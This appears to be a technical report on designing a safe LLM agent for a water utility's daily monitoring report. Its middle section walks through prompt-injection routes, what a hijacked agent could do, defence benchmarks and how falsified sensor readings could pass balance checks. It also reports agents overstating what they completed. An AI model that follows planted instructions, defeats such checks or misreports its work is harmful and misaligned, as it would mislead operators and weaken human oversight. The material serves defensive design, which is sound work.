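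Model-written queries answered many more questions when the prompt described the data better. With a naive prompt, they answered 55% of the questions. After two revisions, which added examples and real field values, they answered 83%. On questions about failure modes, the first prompt had listed the wrong field names, and correcting them raised the score from 30% to 93%. Some of this gain may be specific to the 139 questions, because the researchers tested every revision on the same set. Even so, the utility should give its agent a description, unit and normal range for each tag as well as its name.

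Templates fix the form of a query but cannot guarantee that its values are correct. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months in a company's security operations centre, where the researchers built a tool that wrote log queries for analysts. The early version could not take in the details of an alert, so it filled parameters with generic or invented values. The researchers then let analysts paste in the logs and added worked examples from the analysts' own cases, and analysts used the tool more. The researchers did not measure how many queries were correct, and security logs differ from historians. But an agent that has to guess a tag name could fail in the same way, so it should receive the broker's list of permitted tags.

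A catalogue can also help an agent answer follow-up questions. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* gives the example of asking which sensor positions have had the most faults. An agent could read and sort every maintenance note, but this takes more computation as the database grows. It could instead call a function that counts the faults at one position, then repeat the call for the others.

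The fictional utility uses named calculations for all 20 figures. For follow-up questions, the agent may use the broker's templates and write its own code to analyse the rows, but the report marks any such result as coming from untested code. When a follow-up question keeps coming up, engineers add it to the catalogue.

### Keeping numbers out of the model's text

Code gives the same answer every time it runs on the same data, and an engineer can test it on cases with known answers. A model that does arithmetic in its text offers neither advantage. The survey *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026) describes tools as providing calculations and checkable feedback that a model's own knowledge cannot reliably supply.

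An agent that calculates with code can still get wrong results if the model types in the data itself. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle long inputs, includes a task in which the agent has to find factory sensor readings outside their normal range. In one run the model fetched the correct data for a machine, then wrote different values into its Python code. Although the query and the arithmetic were correct, the finished file listed a normal reading from that machine as abnormal.

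The agent software should therefore pass rows straight from the broker to the code. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial signals, takes this kind of approach. It gives its agent a restricted Python environment with the measurements already loaded, and a separate tool that returns statistics such as the minimum and mean.

The model could still miscopy a number at the last step, when it writes the report. To prevent this, it can write "Station 8 used {energy per cubic metre}" and let ordinary software replace the placeholder with 0.200, its unit and a provenance link. The software should also reject any draft that contains a number the model typed itself, except in names such as "Station 8".

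### How well current agents do on power data

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test, *PowerBench*. They generated two years of hourly readings for 761 fictional power-system devices, along with inspection and fault reports, and wrote 300 questions. In a typical question, the agent must find a device's inspection report, pick the reading furthest from normal, and calculate that reading's mean, maximum and time of maximum over the next 72 hours. Agents had 50 tool calls and 300 seconds per question, and could run Python.

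GPT-5.6-Sol did best of nine models. It got every part of the answer right on 74.2% of questions, averaged over three types:

| Type of question | Every field right | Share of fields right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one device after an inspection | 85.0% | 88.1% |
| Re-apply an alarm rule to one device | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| Compare three to five devices | 48.7% | 74.0% |

Other models did far worse at comparing devices. GLM-5.3 had the highest score on alarm rules, 96.7%, but got only 13.3% of comparisons right. Kimi-K3 fetched about two thirds of the evidence it needed for the comparisons, yet answered only 2.7% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that models with enough evidence fail mainly at calculating each device's result and combining the results.

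When the maintenance planner wants to know which of 200 pumps are getting worse, the agent should call a named calculation that processes all of them and returns a ranked list. It should not work through the pumps one after another and keep the results in its text.

The percentages do not carry over to the utility. The benchmark's data is synthetic and arrives at regular hourly intervals, so it cannot test for the averaging error at Station 8. The time limit also lowered some scores. GPT-5.6-Sol ran out of time on 48% of the five-device questions, whereas the utility's agent has 45 minutes for its report. Newer models will probably do better. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of accuracy at any particular utility.

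This problem persists with real data. Patel and colleagues tried their agents on further equipment and found a completion rate of 26.7% on questions about compressors in metro trains. On 42 questions from a live deployment, a domain expert judged more than 90% of the answers correct. Because results vary this much, the utility can infer little from a supplier's score at one plant about how well an agent would handle its own pumps.

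### Explanations and stated confidence

Agents that explain faults pose a different difficulty, because often nobody knows the right answer at the time. Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, tests its devices every night, and when a test fails, its engineers search the logs for the cause. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, built agents on GPT-5.4 to do this search and write a report with a root cause, evidence from the logs, next steps and a confidence value.

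One study compared a single agent with a team of specialised agents on two real failures, running each setup 30 times per failure, or 120 runs in all. Six practitioners rated a sample report from each combination of setup and failure, and found no consistent difference in quality between the single agent and the team. The single agent took about 40 seconds per report, while the team took about 130 and cost roughly twice as much. A utility therefore has little reason to start with several agents.

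The practitioners found the confidence value hard to interpret, and Jansson and colleagues stress that nobody had calibrated it. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the explanations marked "90% confident" turn out to be right. Without checking this, the value is just more text generated by the model. Some practitioners still wanted low or medium confidence shown near the top of a report, which would help only if explanations with low values are wrong more often.

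Repeating the analysis does not solve this either. The single agent's conclusions varied less from run to run, but Jansson and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the same wrong conclusion every time. Some reports also gave wrong times for the log entries they cited, which made the evidence hard to find. A plausible mistake could influence people even after they put the report aside. One practitioner said that if the agent calls something normal, "you might not even think about looking there".

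The practitioners valued the log evidence most, even when they rejected the explanation. The study was small, covered test equipment and had no independently established causes, so it cannot show how often an agent would correctly identify the cause of a pump fault. Its warning about confidence values applies more readily to the utility, because it depends on whether anyone has compared those values with outcomes. The utility's report should give the readings behind a suspected cause and what would confirm it, and leave out the confidence percentage.

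### How errors add up

If each of the 20 figures is right 99% of the time and errors occur independently, the chance that a whole report is right is about 82% (0.99^20). The supervisor would receive a report with at least one wrong figure on roughly 66 mornings a year. For 99% of reports to be wholly right, each figure would have to be right about 99.95% of the time, which allows one error in 2,000.

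Errors often cluster in the same answers. In PowerBench, GPT-5.6-Sol got 83.3% of fields right when it compared three devices, and each answer had at least 11 fields. If the errors had been independent, at most 13% of the answers would have been entirely correct, but 60% were.

The same could happen at the utility, where a wrong time zone would make most of the 20 figures wrong at once. If each figure is right 99% of the time, the share of fully correct reports could be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors fall on the same morning, to 99%, if all 20 figures are always wrong together. Clustered errors affect fewer reports, but they leave the supervisor with hardly any correct figures to compare with the wrong ones.

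An accuracy of 99% per figure is too low for a report that people use every day without checking, even though not every wrong figure is a critical error.

### Automatic checks

Ordinary software can test each figure before it enters the report. At Station 8, the following checks would catch most of the mistakes:

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range: the figure lies between 0.15 and 0.25 | Confusing litres per second with cubic metres per hour, a factor of 3.6 | Every mistake in the first table |
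| Coverage: at least 95% of the minutes have good original readings | The two hours of bad flow readings and the four-hour gap | Good readings from the wrong tag |
| Time window: all data for a ratio covers the same period | The clock change | The right period for the wrong station |
| Water balance | The target flow used as measured flow | Errors in the power data |
| Comparison with the electricity supplier's meter | kVA treated as kW, and the interpolated power | Errors in the flow data |
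| Second calculation of the volume | The plain mean | A fault that affects both calculations |

The water balance is a mass balance, so the water that leaves the station must go somewhere. Suppose meters in the districts that Station 8 supplies recorded 9,000 cubic metres yesterday. The station's reservoir has a surface of 2,000 square metres and its level rose by 0.4 metres, which adds 800 cubic metres. The total is 9,800, which is 2% less than the 10,000 pumped. The utility allows a difference of 5% for leaks and meter errors. If the agent had used the target flow, it would have calculated 10,800 cubic metres pumped, and the check would have failed.

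The plain mean adds only 240 cubic metres to the day's total, so the error would pass the daily balance. An hourly balance would catch it. In that hour the districts took 350 cubic metres and the reservoir gained 60, for a total of 410, which is close to the correct volume of 420 but far from the 660 given by the plain mean. Engineers should therefore also run a balance over short periods, as long as the reservoir's level sensor is precise enough.

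For the second calculation, the utility can use the running total that many flow meters keep, like a car's odometer. Subtracting yesterday's total from today's gives the volume without any averaging. Running the same agent twice is a weaker check, because it may choose the same wrong tag both times. If the two calculations disagree, the software should withhold the figure and show both results, and the model should not choose between them.

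How much missing data should make an agent refuse to report a figure depends on the figure. A daily average can still be reported if a few minutes are missing. But the sentence "pressure stayed above the minimum all night" needs a reading for every minute, because pressure could have dropped below the minimum during a gap. If readings are missing, the report should instead give the lowest recorded pressure and the times without data.

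Models do not always stop when they have too little data. In one of Patel and colleagues' questions, the agent has to forecast a chiller's energy use, but the chiller's power reading was zero for the six days before the forecast. The right answer is that there is too little data. They also found 122 cases, across about 881 recorded runs, in which an agent overstated what it had completed. Hahn and colleagues addressed missing data by instructing a model to write "Not available in provided data", but did not test how reliably it obeyed. The utility should use ordinary software to enforce the coverage limit and to check that each of the 20 figures is either present or marked as unavailable.

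If these checks catch nine out of ten wrong figures, each published figure is right about 99.9% of the time, and about 98% of reports contain no wrong figure, again assuming independent errors. The real gain will be smaller if the checks share a weakness with the calculation, such as a tag list that names the wrong pump. An attacker can also get past a balance check by changing several readings so that they still agree.

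Checks can reject correct figures too. If they wrongly withhold one correct figure in a hundred, the supervisor will find at least one blank on about 18% of mornings and may press the engineers to loosen the limits. The engineers should instead find out which check fails most often, because the cause may be a drifting meter that needs repair.

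## Guarding against hostile and false data

The automatic checks in the last section catch honest mistakes, but an attacker who wants the morning report to be wrong can get around them in two ways. The first is prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent treats as an instruction. The second is to falsify the measurements, so that the agent queries the right tag, calculates correctly and still reports a false pressure. A model that resists every planted instruction is still vulnerable to the second attack, so the utility needs separate defences.

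### Where hostile text gets in

A row with a time and a pressure leaves no room for an instruction, but operational data also contains a lot of free text:

| Text | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Alarm comments | Control room operators |
| Shift notes | Operators and supervisors |
| Asset descriptions | Engineers, and installers who import them from a manufacturer's file |
| Work orders | Planners, technicians and contractors, and customers if staff paste in their complaints |
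| Device names | Anyone who can configure a device or connect a new one |
| Manuals | The manufacturer, and anyone who can alter the file before it reaches the utility |
| Tool descriptions, which explain to the model what each tool does | The engineers who built the tool, or its supplier at each update |
| The agent's memory, meaning notes it keeps between runs | The agent, and so indirectly anyone whose text it has read |

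An attacker may not need an account to mislead an agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on agents that manage computer systems, in which crafted requests left misleading entries in the monitoring data. Agents that read those entries compromised their own clusters of servers. Software that cleaned the entries according to their structure blocked the attack without hurting normal performance. A utility has the same weakness wherever a log records what an outsider typed, such as the user name in a failed login.

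### What a hijacked read-only agent can do

Planted text can influence which tool an agent selects, the values it supplies and how it interprets earlier results, according to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026). Even if the agent cannot change anything in the plant, an attacker could use it to:

- omit an alarm or a data gap from the report
- reassure the supervisor, for example by calling a real loss of pressure a sensor fault
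- disclose data, by copying readings to a place the attacker can see
- mislead another agent that reads the report and trusts it.

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested how easily planted text can falsify or suppress information. They put the text in synthetic industrial documents or in the prompt, then had five models write new documents from the synthetic ones. When the task was to write work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, attempts to change a fact succeeded in 97% of trials and attempts to suppress one in 27%. Watson and colleagues suggest that models accept a falsification because it resembles an ordinary correction.

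The most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, failed against 11% of all attacks but 45% of falsifications. The 97% figure for falsifications in work orders is an average over five models, so even this model must have accepted more than four fifths of them.

The other four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Half of the attacks added text directly to the prompt, which few attackers could do at the utility. Across all tasks, these attacks succeeded in 73% of trials, and attacks that hid text in documents succeeded in 57%. Even 57% is far too high for an agent whose false statements can be critical errors.

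### Filters and trained resistance

A filter is separate software, often a small AI model, that examines incoming text and removes whatever looks like a planted instruction. Trained resistance is part of the language model itself. The developer trains the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to prioritize the operator's instructions over anything in the data.

Both look better against fixed attacks than against an attacker who adapts. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences in both ways. Their adaptive attacker was a language model that had six rounds to improve its text and learned only how often each version had worked. These are some of the results for agents that used GPT-4o-mini for banking, messaging and travel tasks:

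| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Warns the model before each tool result | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| PIGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | A language model removes planted instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
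| Progent | Blocks tool calls that the task does not call for | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Plans the tool calls first and checks any departure | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive tool calls whose values come from untrusted text | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Separates the model that plans from the model that reads | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The adaptive figure is sometimes lower because the attacker had to write new text and could not fall back on the fixed version.

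The filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. It also deleted harmless text, so agents that used it completed a third fewer tasks. This problem would be worse at a utility, where maintenance notes are full of legitimate instructions. A filter might delete "Do not start Pump 3 until the guard is back on", which the supervisor needs to know. The utility should therefore use a filter to flag suspicious text for a person rather than delete it.

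Newer models resist attacks better. With GPT-5.4-mini and no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded in only 8.7% of cases. But attackers can use newer models too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), for example, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had 16 cooperating AI agents try to make a model call a tool unrelated to its task, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

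Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Three open-weight models (which anyone can download), Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in one scenario each. Argon was still resisting in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts, so the attackers gained a lot by continuing. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Argon resisted through 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios.

Kurakin and colleagues work for Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, and they tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, so the finished product should resist attacks better. Still, their result fits an earlier one they cite, in which researchers in 2025 adapted their attacks to twelve popular defences and raised the success rate from nearly 0% to over 90%.

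A defence can also look strong because its testers gave the attacker too few attempts. *SIEVE* (2025) reports that an attacker who knew the details of its defence, but rewrote each text only once, raised the success rate from 5.9% to just 7.5%.

An attacker would not get 320 tries at the utility's agent, which runs once a night and reports only to staff. But if the utility runs an open-weight model on its own server, an attacker can download the same model and practice attacks on it. This is an argument against the local model that the utility planned to try first, at least if the agent reads free text. If the agent reads only numbers, the model's resistance to attack matters much less.

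### Limiting what planted text can affect

Other defences limit what planted text can do when some of it gets through. CaMeL uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a program that fixes the steps in advance. The second reads the untrusted text but cannot call any tools. Planted text can therefore change a value but not add a step. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks where the values came from.

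This was the most effective defence that Ma and colleagues tested. Across five models, the adaptive attack succeeded in at most 1.8% of cases. But the agents completed only 26–53% of their tasks, compared with 63–90% without the defence.

Progent checks each tool call against a policy that a language model derives from the user's request. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that one handmade adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. On two sets of tasks, completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8% and from 56.3% to 28.5%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. In a second set of more open-ended tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. It completed 43.3% with ROPE, though some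 of the same researchers developed that defence.

The utility would probably lose less, because engineers can fix the steps for its 20 figures beforehand. Precise requests are also safer. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of cases when the request specified everything and in 54% when the request left the choice of action to a document, though the 54% is based on only 24 cases. A request like "Read the shift notes and look into anything unusual" is the riskier type.

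These benchmarks count an attack as successful only if the agent takes an action the attacker wants, so they do not measure whether a monitoring agent's report misleads its reader. Suppose an attacker plants a work order that attributes a loss of pressure at Station 8 to planned maintenance. CaMeL's second model could pass on this false explanation, and the supervisor would read it even though the program ran exactly as intended. A utility can therefore learn little from a success rate near 0% in these tests about its main risk, which is a misleading report.

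The utility can still use the same ideas to protect the contents of its report:

1. Named calculations produce the 20 figures from numbers alone. Ordinary software puts these figures and the night's SCADA alarms into the report, where the model cannot remove or change them.
2. The model chooses its follow-up queries from numbers alone. Once it has received anything derived from free text, the broker refuses all further requests from that run.
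3. A separate model without tools reads the notes and work orders and fills in a form with the station, the start and end times, and one of ten reasons. Software rejects any other content.
4. The report presents each reason as a claim, with the name of the person who wrote it and a link to the original note.

ASD's ACSC also recommends separate roles for reading ("Reader") and acting ("Actuator"). The drawback of the second rule is that the agent cannot query the data again to check a note. If a contractor's note explains a loss of pressure, a person has to check whether the explanation fits the data.

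Removing outbound channels limits disclosure. The firewall already blocks most of them, but the report can also carry data out. If it contains an image stored on an outside server, the reader's mail program may contact that server when the reader opens the report, and the image's address can include data. The utility should send the report without outside images or links. None of the tests above measured this defence, but it works regardless of how an attacker words the planted text.

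### Memory and tool descriptions

Poisoned memory can outlast the text that caused it. If planted text leads the agent to store a note that pressure dips at Station 8 are normal, the agent may play down those dips in later reports even after someone deletes the text. The simplest defence is to give the agent no memory between runs. If engineers want the agent to remember something, they can add that information to the tag's description themselves.

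Tool descriptions need similar care. ASD's ACSC warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that a tool can send instructions back to the model. It recommends a list of approved tools and versions, with descriptions in a standard format that avoids persuasive language. The utility can enforce this by comparing a checksum of each description with the approved one before every run. This check does not help if engineers have approved a harmful description.

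A search found no tests of either attack on an agent that reads plant data, so it is unclear how well these measures for tool descriptions work in practice.

### When the measurements are false

In the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, discovered in 2010, malware recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators while it interfered with the centrifuges. An attacker at a pumping station could do the same with pressure. Who sees the false reading depends on where the attacker changes it:

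| Where the attacker changes the reading | Who sees the false value | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter or station controller | Everyone, including the control room | A separate sensor or a visit |
| Historian | Planners, the agent and its readers | Comparison with the live SCADA value |
| Replica | The agent and its readers | Comparison with the historian |

A false reading from the transmitter or controller also defeats the SCADA low-pressure alarm, the safeguard that allows the agent to send its 06:00 report without review. The alarm and the agent use the same transmitter. If an attacker holds the reading at 5 bar while the real pressure is 1 bar, the alarm does not sound and the agent reports normal pressure. The utility can fix this with a separate pressure switch that has its own link to the control room.

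A fluent report can make false data more convincing. An operator looking at a trend may notice that the line is too smooth, or that last night's curve is identical to Tuesday's. The report removes these clues by replacing the curve with a number and a sentence. The agent may also offer an innocent explanation for a reading that does not fit. A provenance link can add to the false confidence, because it shows that the number came from the database, but not that it was true.

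### Checking readings against the physical process

CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. A technician at Station 8 can read a mechanical pressure gauge or hear whether a pump is running. Such checks are hard to falsify remotely, but they cover only the duration of the visit. A second electronic sensor works all day, but it helps only if it shares no controller, communications link or password with the first.

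Readings from neighbouring stations provide another check. Suppose Station 8 pumps water at 5 bar to Station 9, which is 10 metres higher. The climb lowers the pressure by about 1 bar and friction in the pipe lowers it by another 0.5, so the pressure at Station 9's inlet should be about 3.5 bar. If the real pressure at Station 8 drops to 3 bar while its reading stays at 5, Station 9 will show roughly 1.5 bar. A burst pipe between the stations could cause the same mismatch, and somebody should investigate either way.

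An attacker who knows the process can make most of the mismatch look like friction loss. Friction grows roughly with the square of the flow, so if the attacker also doubles the reported flow, the calculated loss rises from 0.5 to 2 bar. The expected pressure at Station 9 is then 2 bar, much closer to the 1.5 bar it shows.

Station 8's controller handles both the flow meter and the reservoir level, so an attacker can hide the false flow from the check that compares water pumped with water delivered and stored. If the attacker adds 1,000 cubic metres to the day's pumped volume, raising the reported level of the 2,000-square-metre reservoir by half a metre restores the balance without any change to the district meters.

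The attacker cannot keep this up for long, because the reported level has to rise by another half metre every day and would soon be higher than the reservoir's walls. To continue, the attacker also has to falsify the district meters. Someone who controls all three measurements can choose any two freely and calculate the third to match. The utility should therefore give the district meters their own communications link and credentials.

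An attacker who controls only the flow meter can still falsify its readings slightly and pass the check. With the 5% tolerance from the earlier example, the attacker could report anything from about 9,330 to 10,320 cubic metres instead of 10,000. The energy figure would then be between 0.194 and 0.214 kWh per cubic metre instead of 0.200. An error of that size could hide early wear in a pump but not a major failure.

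### Both threats at Station 8

Suppose an attacker wants to disrupt Station 8 or hide a loss of pressure there. The table shows how far the utility's defences would help:

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use planted text to make the agent stop a pump or silence an alarm | Already stopped | The agent has no tool or connection for this |
| Use it to fetch network diagrams or unlisted tags | Already stopped | The broker refuses the request |
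| Use it to send readings to an outside server | Reduced | The firewall blocks other destinations and the report has no outside links, but a cloud model would still receive data |
| Use it to omit an alarm or one of the 20 figures | Stopped by the new defences | Ordinary software inserts them |
| Use it to explain a loss of pressure as planned work | Reduced | The report names the writer, but the supervisor may still believe the claim |
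| Change readings in the historian or replica | Reduced | Comparison with live SCADA values reveals it, if someone compares them |
| Change the pressure reading at the transmitter | Reduced | The separate switch and Station 9 should reveal a large drop |
| Change pressure, flow and reservoir level at the controller | Reduced | The balance exposes a large, lasting falsification but may miss a short one |
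| Make readings agree at Station 8, Station 9 and the district meters, and disable the separate switch | Remains | Every automatic check passes |
| Write a plausible false note as a trusted employee | Remains | The note looks like any other |

Few attackers could falsify all those readings, because they would need access to several systems and good knowledge of the network. Entering the false note takes only one dishonest employee or a stolen password. The supervisor should therefore not dismiss a loss of pressure because of a note alone, and should call the person who is supposed to have done the work.

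Customer complaints can also reveal an attack that the instruments miss. If several people on the same street call about weak pressure, the supervisor should send someone to measure it, even if the report shows a normal night.

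## Reviewing the reports

False notes and honest mistakes that get past the utility's automatic defences reach the shift supervisor or the maintenance planner. They are more likely to notice an error if each finding shows its source and they can compare the finding with information that did not come from the agent.

### Writing findings that people can check

Suppose the agent writes this about Station 22: "Pump 3 is running hot because a bearing is wearing out. The other pumps are normal. Inspect soon." The planner cannot tell which part is a reading and which is a guess. A better version keeps measured values, calculated values, inferences and recommendations apart. It also gives each one a provenance link, which is a reference to the exact query, data and calculation behind it:

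| Kind | Statement | Provenance link |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | The bearing of Pump 3 reached 78 °C at 03:12. | Request 22, bearing temperature tag |
| Calculated | It averaged 71 °C over 24 hours, compared with 62 °C over the previous 28 days. Flow and power were within 2% of their 28-day averages. | Requests 22 and 43, bearing comparison, version 3 |
| Data coverage | There are good temperature readings for 1,380 of 1,440 minutes, and none from 21:00 to 22:00. | Request 22 |
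| Inference | Wear, poor lubrication or a faulty sensor could explain the rise. Higher load is unlikely because flow and power barely changed. | The calculated values above |
| Not examined | Vibration, lubrication records, and the usual temperatures of the other four pumps. | Checklist for hot bearings |
| Recommendation | Measure the temperature by hand before anyone opens the pump. | The inference above |

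In the short version, the agent called the other pumps normal without checking their temperatures against their usual levels. The planner can also see from the longer version that a brief visit with a thermometer might avoid an unnecessary repair.

The model writes only the inference and the recommendation, and ordinary software fills in the rest of the report. The software produces the "not examined" line by comparing the query broker's log with a checklist that engineers keep for each type of finding. If the log has no request for the other pumps' history, the report lists that history as not examined, whatever the model writes.

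The front page should state that the 20 figures draw on 800 of the utility's 6,000 tags. Otherwise a supervisor could think "no problems found" applies to the whole plant.

### What a provenance link can prove

*ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an AI system that runs experiments and writes papers, shows that software can check such links in bulk. The model tags each sentence containing a number with a line in the experiment log, and software tests whether the number is within 5% of the one in the log. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the memory size of a computer chip that the software mistook for a result.

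A reported number can match the source it links to and still be the wrong number. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined numbers in papers by AI research agents and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, run or measure, such as a standard deviation presented as an average. A test that only checked whether a number appeared anywhere in the agent's files would have accepted 87–95% of the unsupported ones. The agent at Station 12 made the same type of error when it reported a real pressure from a neighbouring pump.

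Each link should record the station, pump, quantity, statistic and period, and software should print these details beside the linked number. The reader can then see if a sentence about one pump contains another pump's pressure.

The check also needs data that the writer did not supply. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) altered one figure in the evidence they gave a small language model, then tested two ways of catching the resulting errors. Comparing the model's answers with the altered evidence caught 35% of the errors, and comparing them with the original source caught 77%. With a small reasoning model, the figures were 68% and 90%. The researchers call this an upper bound, so the gain may be smaller in practice. But their own system made a similar mistake in a live test, when it answered a question about Nvidia with figures for AMD and its validator passed every number.

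People may not act on good links either. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit text from a language model, once with ordinary citations and once with a display that matched each claim to its evidence. The researchers trusted the model less with the detailed display, but they didn't edit its text any more than they did with ordinary citations. They were short of time, and some found the display cluttered. In another small study, with eight participants, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that people had trouble interpreting long pieces of evidence.

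The utility should therefore test every link with software and ask people to open only a few. Each link should open a single chart of the hours in question, with the full query one more click away.

### Matching the review to the use

The more harm a mistake could do, the more strictly the utility reviews the output:

| What needs review | Who or what checks it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Every figure | Separate software recalculates it | Before release |
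| Explanations in the 06:00 report | An engineer checks a sample | After release |
| Pump inspections and water samples | The planner or supervisor, by name | Before any work starts |
| Monthly summary to the regulator | A named engineer, then the operations manager who signs it | Before release |

A small program next to the historian recalculates the 20 figures from the original readings, using its own tag list. It runs in small steps overnight to avoid slowing the historian, and sends only the results out through the industrial DMZ. If a result differs from the agent's figure by more than a set tolerance, the usual rule for disagreeing calculations applies. The program uses neither the replica nor the agent's rows, so it can also reveal a fault in either.

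Figures from code the agent wrote are harder to confirm. Software can rerun the code on freshly fetched data, which catches a miscopied number but not faulty logic. The report therefore keeps its "untested code" mark on these figures, and an engineer should check the code before anyone starts work based on them.

The reviewer should be a named person rather than a department. The record should show who reviewed the draft, which links they opened and what they changed. The engineer who maintains the agent should not review the monthly summary, because they may share the assumptions built into the agent about what each tag means. The reviewer also has to receive the draft early enough to reject it without missing the deadline.

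### What sampling can catch

Sampling is cheap, but it protects the reader of any one report very little. Suppose 5% of the daily reports contain an error and an engineer checks a random 10%, missing nothing. On any given day, the chance of catching a wrong report is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Over 30 days, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^30 = 14%

During those 30 days, the utility would send out 1.5 wrong reports on average. It would need almost 600 days of sampling to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the engineer notices only half of the errors, the chance of catching one in 30 days falls to 7%.

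A clean record is also weak evidence. If reviewers find no errors in 36 reports sampled over a year, up to 8% of all reports could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

The utility can estimate how often explanations are wrong by reviewing a random sample of reports. It should also review every report from a night with a storm, a planned outage or an unusual number of data gaps, but keep those results separate, because difficult nights would distort the estimate. When the engineer finds an error, someone should check earlier reports for the same error.

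### A second model as a checker

A second language model can read every draft before release and catch problems visible in the text, such as an explanation that contradicts a figure or a recommendation that does not follow from the evidence. If it also receives the underlying data, it can check whether the data supports each statement.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, in this role. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones (36%). A checker without a language model, which compared the words around each number with the labels in the result files, accepted only 7 of the unsupported numbers (13%), but it also confirmed only about half of the correct ones. Among numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, the two methods agreed in accepting 52, and 51 of those were correct. Ordinary software and a language model therefore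 work better together than either does alone.

The instructions given to a reviewing model also affect how many errors it finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 errors inserted into material for review. Both found only a small fraction, but adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found.

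Using several models adds less protection than it appears to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation:

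n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three leading models, this gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judgments. Ten judgments from smaller models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

Suppose two models at the utility each misjudge the main explanation in 5% of reports. Both would be wrong on about one morning a year if their errors were independent, and on about 11 if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. That correlation comes from a different task, choosing the better of two answers, so the true correlation for pump reports is unknown.

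Buying the checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. In newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different type of model built for making decisions. Possible reasons include similar training and every judge reading the same misleading text.

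The utility should use the second model only to raise objections. If the model objects to a sentence, a person looks at that sentence, but the model's approval never replaces a review. Software should give the model the original readings along with the draft.

### How well people check automated advice

Psychologists first described automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in aviation research. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They concluded that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to attend to, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*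 (2026).

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

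Studies of language models have found similar behaviour. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 draft replies to patients, four of which contained errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design, and epocrates reports the results. The physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and between 13 and 15 of them did not adequately address the errors, although 75% considered the drafts safe.

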